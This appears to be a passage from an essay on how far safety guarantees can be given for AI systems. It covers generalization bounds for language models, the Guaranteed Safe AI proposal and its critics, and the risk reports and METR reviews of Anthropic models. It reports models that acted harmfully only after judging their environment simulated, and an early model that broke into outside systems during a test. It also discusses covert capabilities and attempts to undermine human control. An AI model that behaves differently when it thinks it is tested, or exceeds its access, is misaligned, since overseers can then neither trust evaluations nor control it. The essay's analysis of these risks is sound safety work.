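GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. With 8 million documents, the square-root term in the bound is then 9.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the model fits into a million bits, the term is 0.21. Lotfi and colleagues therefore restrict training to changes that compress extremely well.

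For a model of this size, they proved an error rate of at most 96.4% in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Random guessing among about 50,000 tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time. The bound on the information needed to encode each token is 12.1 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. Guarantees like these for an actual neural network looked out of reach for a long time, but the network's measured performance is far better than the bounds.

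The bound assumes that the documents are independent draws from one distribution and that the new text comes from the same distribution. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by Lotfi and other colleagues, drops the independence assumption and gives bounds for models with 70 billion parameters. However, its theorem covers only newly drawn next tokens in contexts that already occur in the training data, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar contexts, where a safety guarantee matters most.

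Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to predicting text, not to an agent that influences its own inputs. Tests of a model's behavior may also fail to represent deployment. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 scenario as a real simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If a model's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, then test runs and deployment are not samples from the same distribution, however many tests are run.

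### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to bring guarantees to advanced AI starts from explicit models instead of test data. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safe system should come with three components:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
2. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
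3. A **verifier** produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For a system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe generators, lines and demand, and the specification might require that no line overheats. The verifier would then have to show that the controller meets this specification in every case the world model allows. Nobody would need to understand how the controller works internally, since only its outputs matter.

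The guardrail by Bengio (also a co-author of the 2024 paper) and colleagues is a small example of the approach. The guardrail's set of theories serves as the world model, its definition of harm as the specification, and its calculation of the highest plausible risk as the verifier. It also has the approach's typical weakness, because its theorem assumes that the true theory is in the set.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this weakness rules out proofs of safety against the threats people worry about most. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Engineers can model a circuit well enough, but nobody can model a human body or a society well enough to prove that an AI system won't cause a pandemic. Dickson adds that a certificate for a physical system would require continual inspection, because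 someone could alter the hardware after the proof.

A short calculation supports the first point. If each step in the real world differs from the model by at most $\varepsilon$ in probability, then over $T$ steps

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm})\ \le\ P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})+T\varepsilon$$

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk over 10,000 steps is one in a million. If the model is accurate to within one part in 100,000 at each step, the real risk could still be 10%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the model, so a better verifier would hardly help.

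Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model. They propose putting the uncertainty into the model, including the kind of ignorance that infra-Bayesian hypotheses express, so that the certificate covers many possible worlds. But as with the guardrail, a set of worlds broad enough to be trustworthy may rule out almost every useful action. Dalrymple's research programme, Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA backed with £59 million, addresses the worry about scale by aiming at bounded tasks such as managing an electricity grid. This is convincing for those tasks, where I think the approach is most likely to work, but it doesn't settle what to do about a general-purpose agent with internet access.

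By late 2026, verification had advanced much further than the other two components. Checking a long proof by machine had become routine enough for Li and colleagues to do it for a whole paper, but producing the specification and the world model was as hard as before. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. A verifier needs such claims before it can check anything.

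### Assessment without a theorem

Companies instead publish structured arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its overall judgement on misalignment with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely. The report also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which plays the same role as realizability in a theorem. It lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

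Four lines of evidence support the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, though each alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How much stronger they are together depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it 0.8% of the time. If a single cause, such as the model's ability to recognize tests, defeats all four, they all miss it 30% of the time. A theorem would need an explicit assumption about whether the misses are independent.

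In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

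An assessment of this kind can use evidence that cannot be used in a theorem, such as a model's track record, its known weaknesses and the judgement of people who have studied it. It also addresses the actual system and can be revised. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the website ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's rating of this risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports. Since no theorem currently covers these systems, I think a careful assessment is much better than nothing.

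But outsiders can't check it the way they can check a proof. Anyone with a computer can run Li and colleagues' Lean files, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR says much of it can be interpreted in several ways.

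Track records can mislead as well. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. This shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for months, although it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use.

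The October review's main argument also gets weaker with every more capable model, because it rests on what models can't yet do. A theorem doesn't weaken in this way as long as its premises hold.
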